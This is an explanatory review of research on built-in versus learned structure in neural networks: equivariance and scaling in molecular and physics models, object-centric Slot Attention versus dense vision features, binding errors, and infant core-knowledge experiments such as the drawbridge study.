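The best-known comparison of built-in and learned symmetry uses photographs. In 2020, researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, and treats them as tokens. It uses the same weights for every patch but adds a learned position vector to each, so its design does not guarantee the same response when an object moves. When trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With up to 300 million images, it matched or outperformed them.

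Other researchers soon closed much of the gap on the smaller dataset with stronger data augmentation and better training methods. Convolutional networks then caught up on larger datasets, after researchers modernised their design and trained them with comparable amounts of computing power. The early results therefore reflected training methods as well as architecture, a problem that also affects the studies of molecules and moving objects. Most large vision models are now transformers, but convolutional networks remain common where data or computing power is limited.

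### Constant and growing advantages

In many tasks, a network's error falls as a power of training compute: error = F × C^−γ, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, F is a constant, and γ is the scaling exponent. Built-in symmetry could lower F, which would reduce the error by the same factor at every level of compute, or raise γ, which would make the advantage grow with compute. The exponents in the following figures are invented.

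| Compute C | Plain network, C^−0.2 | Network with a better exponent, C^−0.3 | Network with half the plain network's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.0020 | 0.0079 |

The better exponent gives a twofold advantage at C = 1,000, fourfold at 1 million and eightfold at 1 billion. The constant advantage stays at twofold, which is still valuable because the plain network needs 32 times as much compute to halve its error.

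### Rigid bodies: a constant advantage

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, compared a standard transformer with one that has built-in equivariance to rotations, translations and reflections. They kept the two networks as similar as they could in other respects. Each network received two successive frames of a simulated scene in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide, and predicted the positions of all the objects' corners in the next frame. Gravity gives a scene a preferred direction, so the researchers supplied that direction to the networks and rotated it with the scene to make the symmetry exact.

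With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer had roughly half the error of the standard one at every compute level from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The fitted error curves were 1.03 × C^−0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.14 × C^−0.236 for the equivariant one, where C is the number of operations. These curves imply that the advantage shrank from a factor of 2.3 to 1.8, but the confidence intervals for the two exponents overlap almost entirely, so the results are consistent with a constant advantage. At the fitted exponent, the standard transformer would need about 13 times the compute to halve its error.

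Brehmer and colleagues also fixed compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. The equivariant transformer's lead widened as data became scarcer. Augmentation made the standard transformer equally data-efficient when training repeated the same examples thousands of times, but it made no difference when training used each example only once. In this experiment, augmentation could make up for a shortage of data but did not remove the equivariant transformer's advantage in compute.

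### Force fields: a growing advantage

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four types of graph network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using 34 million samples from Open Molecules 2025, a large collection of quantum-mechanical calculations. They fitted separate exponents for compute, amount of data and number of parameters. The last column follows from the compute exponents.

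| Network | Geometric information | Compute exponent | Data exponent | Parameter exponent | Fall in error for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, with no rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 2.7-fold |
| EGNN | Arrows | 0.173 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 3.3-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 5.8-fold |
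| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.403 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 16-fold |

The ranking was the same for training time on identical hardware. Within eSEN, raising the maximum tensor order from 2 to 4 also improved the exponent.

The penalty did not have this effect. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added it to the unconstrained network with λ = 1 and five rotated copies of each example. The compute exponent didn't change, and each training step took six times as much compute. In a separate test, they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes. The unconstrained network eventually overfitted, meaning that it kept improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. Augmentation prevented this and restored an exponent of about 0.14, but eSEN's lead continued to grow.

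Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry matters more at larger scales, but the table supports a narrower claim. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation by design, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Going from a network without rotational symmetry to the simplest equivariant one adds only 0.03. Most of the improvement therefore comes from differences among networks that already have the symmetry, such as how much geometric detail they can represent.

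Adding higher-order tensors to a network does not always improve its predictions. In *Universal and efficient graph neural networks with dynamic attention* (2026), a network with tensors up to order 2 predicted the energies of small organic molecules better than one with tensors up to order 3 for most training set sizes. Creed and colleagues add that the efficiency gains from equivariance often disappear when researchers control for the extra parameters it brings.

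### Successful models without built-in equivariance

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, attached a local coordinate frame to each amino acid. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the module that used these frames with a diffusion module, a network that starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. The diffusion module works on raw coordinates, which are randomly rotated and translated during training. Abramson and colleagues found that the architecture didn't need built-in equivariance, and omitted it for simplicity. They had already observed that removing most of the old module's complexity reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy only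 slightly, and the frames were awkward for molecules other than proteins.

AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessor, but removing equivariance was only one of many changes. Its largest component computes a description of pairs of molecular units and passes it to the diffusion module. The diffusion module is the network without equivariance, and it makes only part of the prediction.

*Swallowing the Bitter Pill* (2023) made the same choice for conformers, the different three-dimensional shapes that a flexible molecule can take. Its title alludes to Richard Sutton's essay on the long-run success of general methods. *A standard transformer and attention with linear biases for molecular conformer generation* (2025) reports that the *Bitter Pill* model reached a typical error of 0.39 ångströms on a benchmark of drug-like molecules, compared with 0.69 for an earlier model without equivariance.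 The *Bitter Pill* model covered the range of true shapes well, but many of the shapes it generated were less accurate. A later equivariant model, ET-Flow, generated more accurate shapes.

Ding and Hofmann (2025), in *Scalable Non-Equivariant 3D Molecule Generation via Rotational Alignment*, took an approach between building in symmetry and learning it from data. Their program learns to rotate each molecule into a standard orientation, then trains an ordinary diffusion model on the aligned molecules. The results were about as good as those of the best equivariant models, and training and generation took less computation.

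Equivariance has since returned to protein modelling. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Genesis Molecular AI that uses both an equivariant diffusion module and augmentation. Counting the best of five attempts, it placed drug-like molecules accurately and without physical errors in 85.2% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. Dobles and colleagues hypothesise that equivariance contributed significantly, but they also added a large synthetic dataset and other improvements, so Pearl's results, like AlphaFold 3's, don't isolate the effect of equivariance.

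### Why the results disagree

Creed and colleagues describe the choice between built-in and learned equivariance as an ongoing debate. Part of the disagreement is about how exact a symmetry has to be. The laws behind molecular forces have no preferred direction, but many real datasets follow a symmetry only approximately. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) notes that measurements may be noisy or biased, and that a hard constraint can then make both training and predictions worse.

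When a symmetry is exact, large networks can learn it closely. In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) built a molecular transformer, AllScAIP, without built-in rotational equivariance. They used it to predict the forces on a molecule before and after a random rotation, and compared the directions. The average cosine of the angle between the two was 0.68 before training and 0.9999 (about 0.8 degrees) afterwards, equal to that of a leading equivariant model.

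That result depends on training data covering many orientations. In a small synthetic test, *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) found that augmentation with all rotations removed the difference in task performance, though the symmetry never became exact. If augmentation covers only some orientations, a plain network has no built-in way to extend the symmetry to the rest.

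The task also matters. A predicted protein structure is equally correct in any orientation, whereas a force must point the right way relative to the molecule. This difference may explain why AlphaFold 3 and the conformer models could drop equivariance so easily. It cannot be the full explanation, because AllScAIP and the billion-parameter transformer that Kreiman and colleagues trained both predict forces.

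A more important difference between these studies is the baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found standard transformers unstable on their task, so they used a message-passing network as their unconstrained model, and it became less accurate as they added layers. But Kreiman and colleagues trained a transformer on molecules from the same collection, and it was competitive with a version of eSEN. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers and found a constant advantage.

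The figures for AllScAIP also look more like a constant advantage. Without its optional features for angles and distances, AllScAIP had a force error 11% higher than a medium-sized eSEN's with 4 million training examples, and 10% higher with 102 million. The gap did not widen with more data, though these are only two points and AllScAIP made fewer passes through the larger dataset during training. AllScAIP predicted energies more accurately than eSEN. Its attention between all atoms seems to explain this, because its energy error rose above eSEN's when Qu and colleagues removed that component.

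A model that uses fewer operations can still take longer to run, depending on the hardware. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same nominal compute could differ up to tenfold in training time, and that their equivariant code used the chips less efficiently. A difference that large would cancel most of the 13-fold reduction in compute. With the same training compute, Kreiman and colleagues' transformer trained and ran faster than their 6-million-parameter eSEN, despite being far larger. But eSEN kept its advantage in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's timings, and newer software is making equivariant models faster. In Pearl, specialised code made training 15% faster and predictions 10 to 80% faster.

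None of these experiments settles what happens at much larger scales. Brehmer and colleagues stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh stopped at the largest models that fit on a single 40-gigabyte chip. Qu and colleagues tested how the value of built-in geometry changes with scale by removing AllScAIP's features for angles and distances, but these features only guide the model and do not enforce equivariance.

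| Parameters | Training examples | Change in energy error without the features | Change in force error without the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | +20% | +9% |
| 35 million | 102 million | +15% | +9% |
| 85 million | 4 million | +8% | +10% |
| 85 million | 102 million | −4% | +3% |

The features became nearly unnecessary only when both the model and the dataset were large. With the smaller model, the features still helped even with 102 million examples. Qu and colleagues also kept several hard constraints, including symmetry under translation and renumbering and the conservation of energy, because they consider these difficult to learn with high precision.

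## Representing a scene as separate objects

A graph network takes a list of entities as input, but a camera produces a grid of pixels. A system must therefore turn the pixels into descriptions of separate objects before the network can compute relations between them. People do this without effort, and within months of birth, infants seem to treat the world as made of lasting objects. Some researchers build this step into the architecture, while others argue that networks trained on enough images learn to separate objects without this built-in step.

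### The binding problem

Suppose a network has one unit for each colour and one for each kind of fruit. A red apple next to a green pear activates four units: red, green, apple and pear. A green apple next to a red pear activates the same four, so later layers can't tell the two scenes apart. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, use this example to introduce the binding problem, which is how a system keeps track of which features belong to the same object. They divide it into three functions:

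- Segregation splits the input into objects.
- Representation keeps each object's features together and apart from those of other objects.
- Composition uses the objects to reason about new combinations and relations, such as whether the apple is to the left of the pear.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines binding information exactly. Let F be the features present in a scene, O the objects present (each a combination of features), and Z the network's internal vectors. The binding information in Z is I(O; Z | F), the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about O once F is known. The two fruit scenes have the same F, so if they are the only possible scenes and are equally likely, knowing F leaves one bit of uncertainty about O. A network that records only the four features has zero bits of binding information, and a network that also records the pairing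 has one bit.

### How Slot Attention divides an image

The best-known way to build in separate objects is Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A slot is a vector meant to hold the description of one object. The method works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into feature vectors xᵢ, one for each location, which include the location's position.
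2. The program draws a fixed number of slots sⱼ at random from a single learned distribution.
3. It computes a score for every location and slot: Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D, where k and q are learned linear maps and D is the length of the vectors they produce.
4. It turns the scores at each location into shares that add up to 1 across the slots: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).
5. Each slot receives a weighted average of the features: uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ, where v is another learned linear map.
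6. A small recurrent network, the same for every slot, combines uⱼ with the old slot to produce a new one.
7. The program repeats steps 3 to 6, three times in all during training.

Step 4 is the main difference from a transformer. In a transformer, each token's weights add up to 1 over the tokens it reads from, so several slots using that rule could all read from the same conspicuous object and ignore the rest of the scene. In Slot Attention, a larger share for one slot means smaller shares for the others, and this is the sense in which slots compete. Here is one round with two slots and three locations, two on a red ball and one on a blue cube:

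| Location | Score for slot A | Score for slot B | Share of slot A | Share of slot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left side of ball | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Right side of ball | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Cube | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

In step 5, the ball supplies 94 per cent of slot A's average (1.76 out of 1.88), and the cube supplies 79 per cent of slot B's (0.88 out of 1.12). Slot A now resembles the ball more closely, so its scores for the ball can rise in the next round. Scores of 4 and 0, for example, would give shares of 0.98 and 0.02. The slots start with random values because two identical slots would each get a share of one half and stay identical. All slots use the same functions, so any slot can describe any object, and the program can use more slots in testing than in training.

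Training needs no labels. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, and the masks divide each pixel among the slots in the same way as the shares in step 4. The program adds up the masked pictures, and training reduces the squared difference between the sum and the original image. Although nothing in the program defines an object, giving each object its own slot is an efficient way to reconstruct the image, because a slot holds too few numbers to describe a whole scene in detail and the pixels of an object such as a plain red ball are easy to predict from one another.

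On computer-generated scenes of up to six simple shapes, Slot Attention's masks scored 98.8 per cent for agreement with the true objects, where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect match. A version with an ordinary fully connected network in place of Slot Attention scored 60.4 per cent. When Locatello and colleagues raised the number of slots from 7 to 11, the trained model still separated objects well in scenes of up to ten. This is combinatorial generalisation, though in very simple scenes.

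### DINOSAUR and pretrained features

Locatello and colleagues correctly expected their method to work poorly on complicated textures and backgrounds. Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, tested a stronger version on rendered scenes of realistic objects, where it did about as well as cutting the image into regular blocks. On photographs, its groupings had little to do with objects. They argue that a network can quickly reduce pixel error by matching colours, which identify objects only in simple scenes. Making the network larger did not solve the problem.

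DINOSAUR reconstructs image features rather than pixels. The features come from DINO, a vision transformer pretrained on photographs without labels, which produces a vector for each patch of an image. They are dense, meaning that they cover the whole image with no explicit division into objects. Patches of the same object tend to have similar vectors even if their colours differ. DINOSAUR keeps DINO's weights fixed, groups the vectors with Slot Attention and trains the slots to reconstruct them by minimising ‖y − h‖², where h is DINO's output and y is the reconstruction. It was the first unsupervised slot model to work on varied real photographs. Earlier systems had needed extra cues such as depth or motion.

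DINOSAUR's inductive bias therefore comes from both its architecture, which fixes the number of slots and makes them compete, and DINO's pretraining, which determines which patches count as alike. Because the number of slots is fixed, a scene may have fewer objects than slots, and several slots may then split one object. In *When Slots Compete*, Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) merged slots whose attention overlapped strongly. On one set of photographs, merging slots during training raised the average overlap between true objects and their best-matching masks from 44.0 to 47.8 per cent.

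### Object structure in dense features

If DINO's features already group the patches of an object, slots may be unnecessary. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for this grouping with a probe, a small classifier trained on the outputs of a network whose weights stay fixed. The probe takes the vectors x and y of two patches and uses the score xᵀWy + b, where W and b are learned, to predict whether the patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. The probe reached 90.2 per cent on a large version of DINOv2, DINO's successor, and 82.9 per cent on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. On MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches, it reached only 76.3 per cent.

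All three networks are vision transformers, so the architecture alone does not produce the grouping. Li and colleagues attribute it to the training objective. DINO, for example, learns to give consistent outputs for different altered views of the same image, which favours features that stay with an object across those views.

The grouping is imperfect, however. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that it weakens with distance. For the largest objects, the probe gave two patches of the same object a 74 per cent probability of belonging together when they were less than three patches apart, but only 50 per cent at 22 to 32 patches. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two cars, than two objects of different classes. Some of the apparent grouping by object therefore reflects similarity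 between neighbouring patches, or the class of object each patch shows.

### New combinations in synthetic scenes

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, compared slots with dense features on questions about new combinations of familiar properties. They generated images in three synthetic worlds. In CLEVRTex, for example, 8 shapes, 3 sizes and 8 materials give 192 possible objects. They reserved 20 per cent of the objects for testing and trained on 80 per cent (easy), 40 per cent (medium) or 20 per cent (hard). In Super-CLEVR, which has far more possible objects, they trained on 10, 5 or 1 per cent.

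A transformer trained from scratch received a question about each image, along with either DINOv2's 256 patch vectors or 7 slots from a DINOSAUR model built on DINOv2. The small transformer had two layers and the larger one had five. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the reserved objects.

| World and split | Dense, small transformer | Slots, small transformer | Dense, larger transformer | Slots, larger transformer |
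|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 |
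| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

With the small transformer, slots led in eight of the nine comparisons. With the larger one, dense features led on every easy split and practically tied with slots on every hard split. Slots also needed less data and computation. On MOVi-C easy, dense features with the larger transformer overtook slots only when training used all 40,000 images. On Super-CLEVR easy, dense features needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots' best result.

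Having fewer vectors does not explain the advantage of slots. Kapl and colleagues also reduced the dense features to seven vectors, using ordinary clustering and a learned attention layer, and both methods generally did worse than slots. But they trained the slot models on images from each synthetic world while keeping DINOv2's weights fixed, so some of the advantage may come from that training.

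Perfect object descriptions did not solve the task either. When the larger transformer received the true properties of every object instead of an image, it answered 99.2 per cent of questions correctly after training on the easy split of CLEVRTex, but only 76.2 per cent after training on the hard split. Separating the objects is therefore not enough, because the network that reasons about them must also generalise.

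### Photographs and pretrained language models

In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected slots and dense features to pretrained language models. They first trained a small network to convert the visual vectors into a form the language model could use, then trained the network and the language model together on questions and instructions about images. They tested four slot methods. DINOSAURv2, FT-DINO and GLASS build on DINOv2, and SPOT builds on the original DINO.

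The gap was largest on RefCOCO, where the model must find the part of a photograph that a phrase describes. Each cell lists the scores on RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, the benchmark's three versions.

| Visual input | Phi-4 (3.8 billion parameters) | Vicuna (7 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, dense | 65.5 / 59.8 / 61.6 | 67.4 / 58.7 / 63.3 | 69.5 / 52.3 / 62.2 |
| FT-DINO, slots | 43.9 / 34.8 / 39.6 | 45.1 / 40.7 / 43.4 | 41.4 / 32.6 / 37.2 |
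| GLASS, slots | 39.3 / 27.7 / 32.1 | 39.7 / 33.3 / 37.5 | 37.3 / 27.6 / 31.0 |
| DINOSAURv2, slots | 31.0 / 21.0 / 37.9 | 35.5 / 29.8 / 34.0 | 29.6 / 24.2 / 29.0 |
| Original DINO, dense | 46.2 / 37.2 / 42.4 | 53.3 / 43.2 / 47.7 | 46.5 / 39.7 / 45.5 |
| SPOT, slots | 25.5 / 17.0 / 21.9 | 23.2 / 16.4 / 22.1 | 27.1 / 19.2 / 24.0 |

FT-DINO was the best slot method here, but it scored lower than even the dense features of the original DINO in every comparison. The gaps were smaller on other tests. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture, Vicuna scored 86.8 with dense DINOv2 features and 82.3 with FT-DINO's slots.

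Slot methods beat dense features in a few cases. On CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial judgement, SPOT scored higher than the original DINO when paired with Vicuna (55.2 to 54.4), and GLASS scored higher than DINOv2 when paired with the smallest Qwen model (46.7 to 44.3). Several of these leads came from questions about depth and distance. On counting with Phi-4, dense DINOv2 features scored 56.1 and the best slot method scored 46.4, even though having one vector per object should make counting easier.

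Seven slots might be too few, so Dey and colleagues also ran FT-DINO with 64 and 144 slots. In a further comparison, they kept each slot's mask but replaced its vector with the plain average of the DINOv2 features inside the mask. The POPE and CV-Bench scores are for Vicuna. The last two columns show how often a linear classifier named an object's category correctly.

| Number of slots | POPE, slots | POPE, averages | CV-Bench, slots | CV-Bench, averages | Category, slots | Category, averages |
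|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 82.3 | 83.0 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 61.2 |
| 64 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 58.2 | 66.4 | 74.6 |
| 144 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 56.9 | 58.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 |

Although FT-DINO was trained with only seven slots, giving it more made categories much easier to identify but barely improved the language model's answers. Averages taken within FT-DINO's masks were better than its slots throughout, so its slot vectors lose information that averaging within the masks keeps. DINOSAURv2's slots and averages performed about equally well. Its masks were less accurate than FT-DINO's, and the language model answered questions less well with DINOSAURv2's averages than with those from FT-DINO's seven masks.

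Dey and colleagues also compared the masks directly with Li and colleagues' same-object probe. For slots, they counted two patches as part of the same object if both went to the same slot. The figures are percentages of correct decisions on photographs with at least five objects.

| Method | Large objects | Medium objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense features with probe | 71.1 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
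| FT-DINO | 75.4 | 76.9 | 69.8 |
| DINOSAUR | 68.3 | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| GLASS | 69.0 | 67.2 | 62.1 |

FT-DINO's lead on large objects fits Singal's finding that the signal in dense features fades with distance. But the comparison gives dense features an advantage, because the probe was trained on images in which people had marked the objects, and the slot methods had no such labels.

### Whether the two results conflict

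The two studies mostly tested different conditions. Kapl and colleagues used synthetic images, slot models trained on those images, small question-answering networks and deliberately unfamiliar combinations. Dey and colleagues used photographs, general-purpose slot models, large pretrained language models and standard benchmarks that do not control which combinations are new.

The two studies show similar trends where their conditions overlap. In Kapl and colleagues' experiments, dense features gained more from a larger transformer and more varied data. Dey and colleagues went much further in that direction. On GQA, a set of questions about objects and relations in photographs, DINOv2's lead over FT-DINO grew from 4.6 points with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 8.2 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Apparently, a strong language model can find the objects in dense features, while a small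 network benefits if they are already separated. Neither study tested a large language model on carefully withheld combinations, so it is still unclear whether slots would help there.

Some of the disagreement is about how to judge a small loss. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, also attached slots to pretrained language models and called them competitive. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, DINOv2 scored 61.8 per cent on GQA using 196 vectors, and their best slot method scored 58.3 using seven. A model given random noise instead of an image scored 40.3, so the slots kept about five-sixths of the benefit of the image with one twenty-eighth as many vectors. The slots compressed the image impressively, but this result is not evidence that they improve reasoning.

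### The assumption of objects and the use of slots

The comparison with averages suggests that slots did poorly because they lose information, rather than because dividing scenes into objects is a mistake. An average over a mask is also one vector per region, so it keeps the assumption of separate objects. With FT-DINO's seven masks, averages scored 58.5 on CV-Bench, close to the 59.2 of the full dense features. Better masks also gave better answers when the vectors came from the same averaging procedure. However, the comparison did not include RefCOCO, where slots were furthest behind.

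Using slots means assuming that objects exist, that a scene has one correct division into a fixed number of parts, and that a short vector can describe each part. In Kapl and colleagues' experiments, seven slots with 1,792 numbers in total replaced dense features with 98,304. The right division also depends on the question being asked, since a handle is both an object and part of a mug. Dense features leave that choice open. Dey and colleagues found that the probe could pick out smaller or larger things depending on how much similarity it required before grouping two patches.

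### Binding failures with dense features

Systems that use dense features still face the binding problem. In one experiment that Huang and colleagues describe, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, was less accurate at describing scenes when more of the objects shared features. In another, a model given a grid of patterns combined shapes from neighbouring cells and reported a triangle with an X inside it. Giving the model each cell as a separate image greatly reduced such errors. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) links mistakes in visual search and colour comparison to overlap between models' internal vectors for different features, with more overlap causing more confusion.

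When a model wrongly reports which properties belong to which object, its visual features often contain the correct information. Huang and colleagues found that, in scenes with several objects, the single token a vision transformer uses to summarise an image holds less than half of this binding information, while the patch tokens together hold nearly all of it. A system that relies on the summary token therefore loses many of the pairings. But many vision-language models use the patch tokens and still make binding errors.

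Dey and colleagues traced part of the problem to the language model. They blacked out everything in a photograph except the objects named in the question, which raised Qwen-2.5-VL's POPE score from 78.7 to 81.9 and LLaVA-1.5's from 80.5 to 81.7. Performance also improved when they left the photograph intact and replaced only the background tokens before they reached the language model. The irrelevant objects were therefore interfering after the visual network had processed the image. Both models are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the effect may be smaller in newer ones.

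Systems can also separate objects while answering, without first compressing them into slots. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied models that refer to objects one at a time by their coordinates, much as people are thought to attend to objects in turn. Fine-tuning a model to do this on new tasks eliminated its binding errors on those tasks and let it handle new combinations.

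## What infants are said to know from birth

Much of the case for building a concept of objects into machines comes from research on babies. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's core-knowledge hypothesis holds that infants begin life with a few specialised systems for understanding objects, agents, number and space. If it is right, evolution has built into infants some of the structure that engineers usually leave for networks to learn.

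### The proposed systems

*Core knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) proposed that the mind has four core systems and possibly a fifth, which would distinguish members of one's own social group from outsiders. It rejected two older views, that the mind is a single general-purpose learning system and that it is a collection of hundreds of special-purpose devices. Spelke's book *What Babies Know* (2022) has chapters on six systems. It adds one for the forms of things, and its social system deals with shared experience and lasting relationships. The table draws on the 2007 paper and Spelke's summary of the book, *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024).

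| System | What it represents | Limits in young children |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Solid bodies that move as wholes, follow connected paths and affect one another only by touching | Tracks about three at a time |
| Agents | Beings that pursue goals by efficient means | Does not include which goals people are likely to have |
| Number | Approximate quantities of things seen or heard | Newborns can match 4 or 12 sounds to pictures with the same number of objects, but not when the choice is between 4 and 8 |
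| Places | Distances and directions of surfaces such as walls | Disoriented toddlers ignore the colour of the walls |
| Forms | Shapes and uses of kinds of things, perhaps especially plants | Little studied |
| Social beings | Individuals who share attention and emotion and form lasting bonds | Seems to switch off when people are handling objects |

The object system has three main principles. Cohesion means that an object moves as a connected whole. Continuity means that it moves along an unbroken path. Contact means that objects do not act on one another at a distance. For example, if a ball goes behind one screen and a ball comes out from behind another, but nothing crosses the gap between the screens, continuity implies that there are two balls.

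Infants seem to rely on these principles more than on appearance. In one experiment that Spelke describes, 10-month-olds watched a toy duck and a shoe emerge in turn from opposite sides of a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two, although they had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different. In another, four-month-olds saw a rod whose middle was hidden. They treated the two visible ends as one object only if the ends moved together. DINOSAUR, by contrast, groups the parts of a still image by how similar their features are.

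According to Spelke, a core system appears early, works in much the same way throughout life, and exists in other animals. It operates automatically and unconsciously, and explicit beliefs do not change it. It represents abstract properties, such as solidity, that nobody can see directly. Spelke argues that these features belong together because a system that evolved in a distant ancestor had to suit many bodies and habitats. However, other early abilities, such as sorting speech sounds into categories, share several of these features, so the features alone may not identify a special kind of knowledge.

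### The drawbridge experiment

Jean Piaget, whose theory of child development dominated the field for much of the twentieth century, observed that infants do not search for a hidden toy until they are about nine months old. Piaget concluded that younger infants lack object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. But searching also requires a child to plan two actions, removing the cover and then grasping the toy. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, therefore devised a test that required only looking:

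1. The infant watches a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, with nothing behind it. This continues until the infant's looking time has fallen by at least half, a process called habituation.
2. The experimenters place a yellow box behind the screen, in its path, and let the infant see it.
3. The infant then sees two events in alternation, three times each. In the possible event, the screen rises, hides the box, stops against it at 120 degrees and swings back. In the impossible event, the screen swings through the full 180 degrees as if the box had gone, then returns to reveal the box still in place.

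Observers who could not see the display recorded how long the infant looked. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, or after two minutes of looking.

The 21 infants, about five and a half months old, looked longer at the impossible event, even though it repeated the full swing they had already grown bored with. If they had preferred a new movement, they would have looked longer at the possible event. If they had had no preference, a difference this large would have arisen by chance about once in 2,500 experiments.

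A control experiment with 22 other infants tested whether the full swing was more interesting in itself. The box stood beside the screen's path, so neither swing was impossible, and the infants showed no overall preference. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that infants of this age know that a hidden box still exists and that one solid object cannot pass through another.

### The familiarity objection

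Infants do not always prefer what is new. If they have not finished taking something in, they may prefer to see more of it. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that this could explain the drawbridge result, and set out the two explanations in one equation:

looking time = L ± C ± B ± P

L is the general level of looking. C is the effect of a change in the screen's swing since habituation, B is the effect of adding or removing the box, and P is the effect of impossibility. Each effect is added if the change or impossibility is present and subtracted otherwise. A negative C means that infants prefer the familiar swing.

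After habituation to the full swing without a box, the equation gives:

- impossible event: L − C + B + P
- possible event: L + C + B − P

The difference is 2P − 2C, so infants will look longer at the impossible event if they are surprised (P is positive) or if they prefer the familiar swing (C is negative). The original experiment can't separate these explanations. To separate them, researchers can habituate a second group of infants to the possible event, with its shorter swing, which makes the difference 2P + 2C. Suppose the first group looks 10 seconds longer at the impossible event. The second group should do the same if surprise is the whole explanation, but should look 10 seconds longer at the possible event if familiarity is.

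Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events, 12 per event, and then showed them all the same four test events. They concluded that novelty and familiarity, not impossibility, explained the looking times. In a second experiment, 52 infants saw a swing without a box on either three or seven trials before the test. Those given only three trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

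This is a serious objection, but the 1985 control experiment counts against it. The infants in it were also used to the full swing, so a preference for familiar movement should have made them look longer at it too. Overall they did not, although infants who saw the full swing first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials. The experiment by Bogartz and colleagues also gave each infant only one trial per test event, so it could have missed a modest effect of surprise. The drawbridge result is therefore weak evidence on its own.

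Later experiments used other controls. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes one without habituation. Infants aged four and a half months looked longer when a hand released a box in mid-air and the box stayed there than when the hand released it on a platform. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

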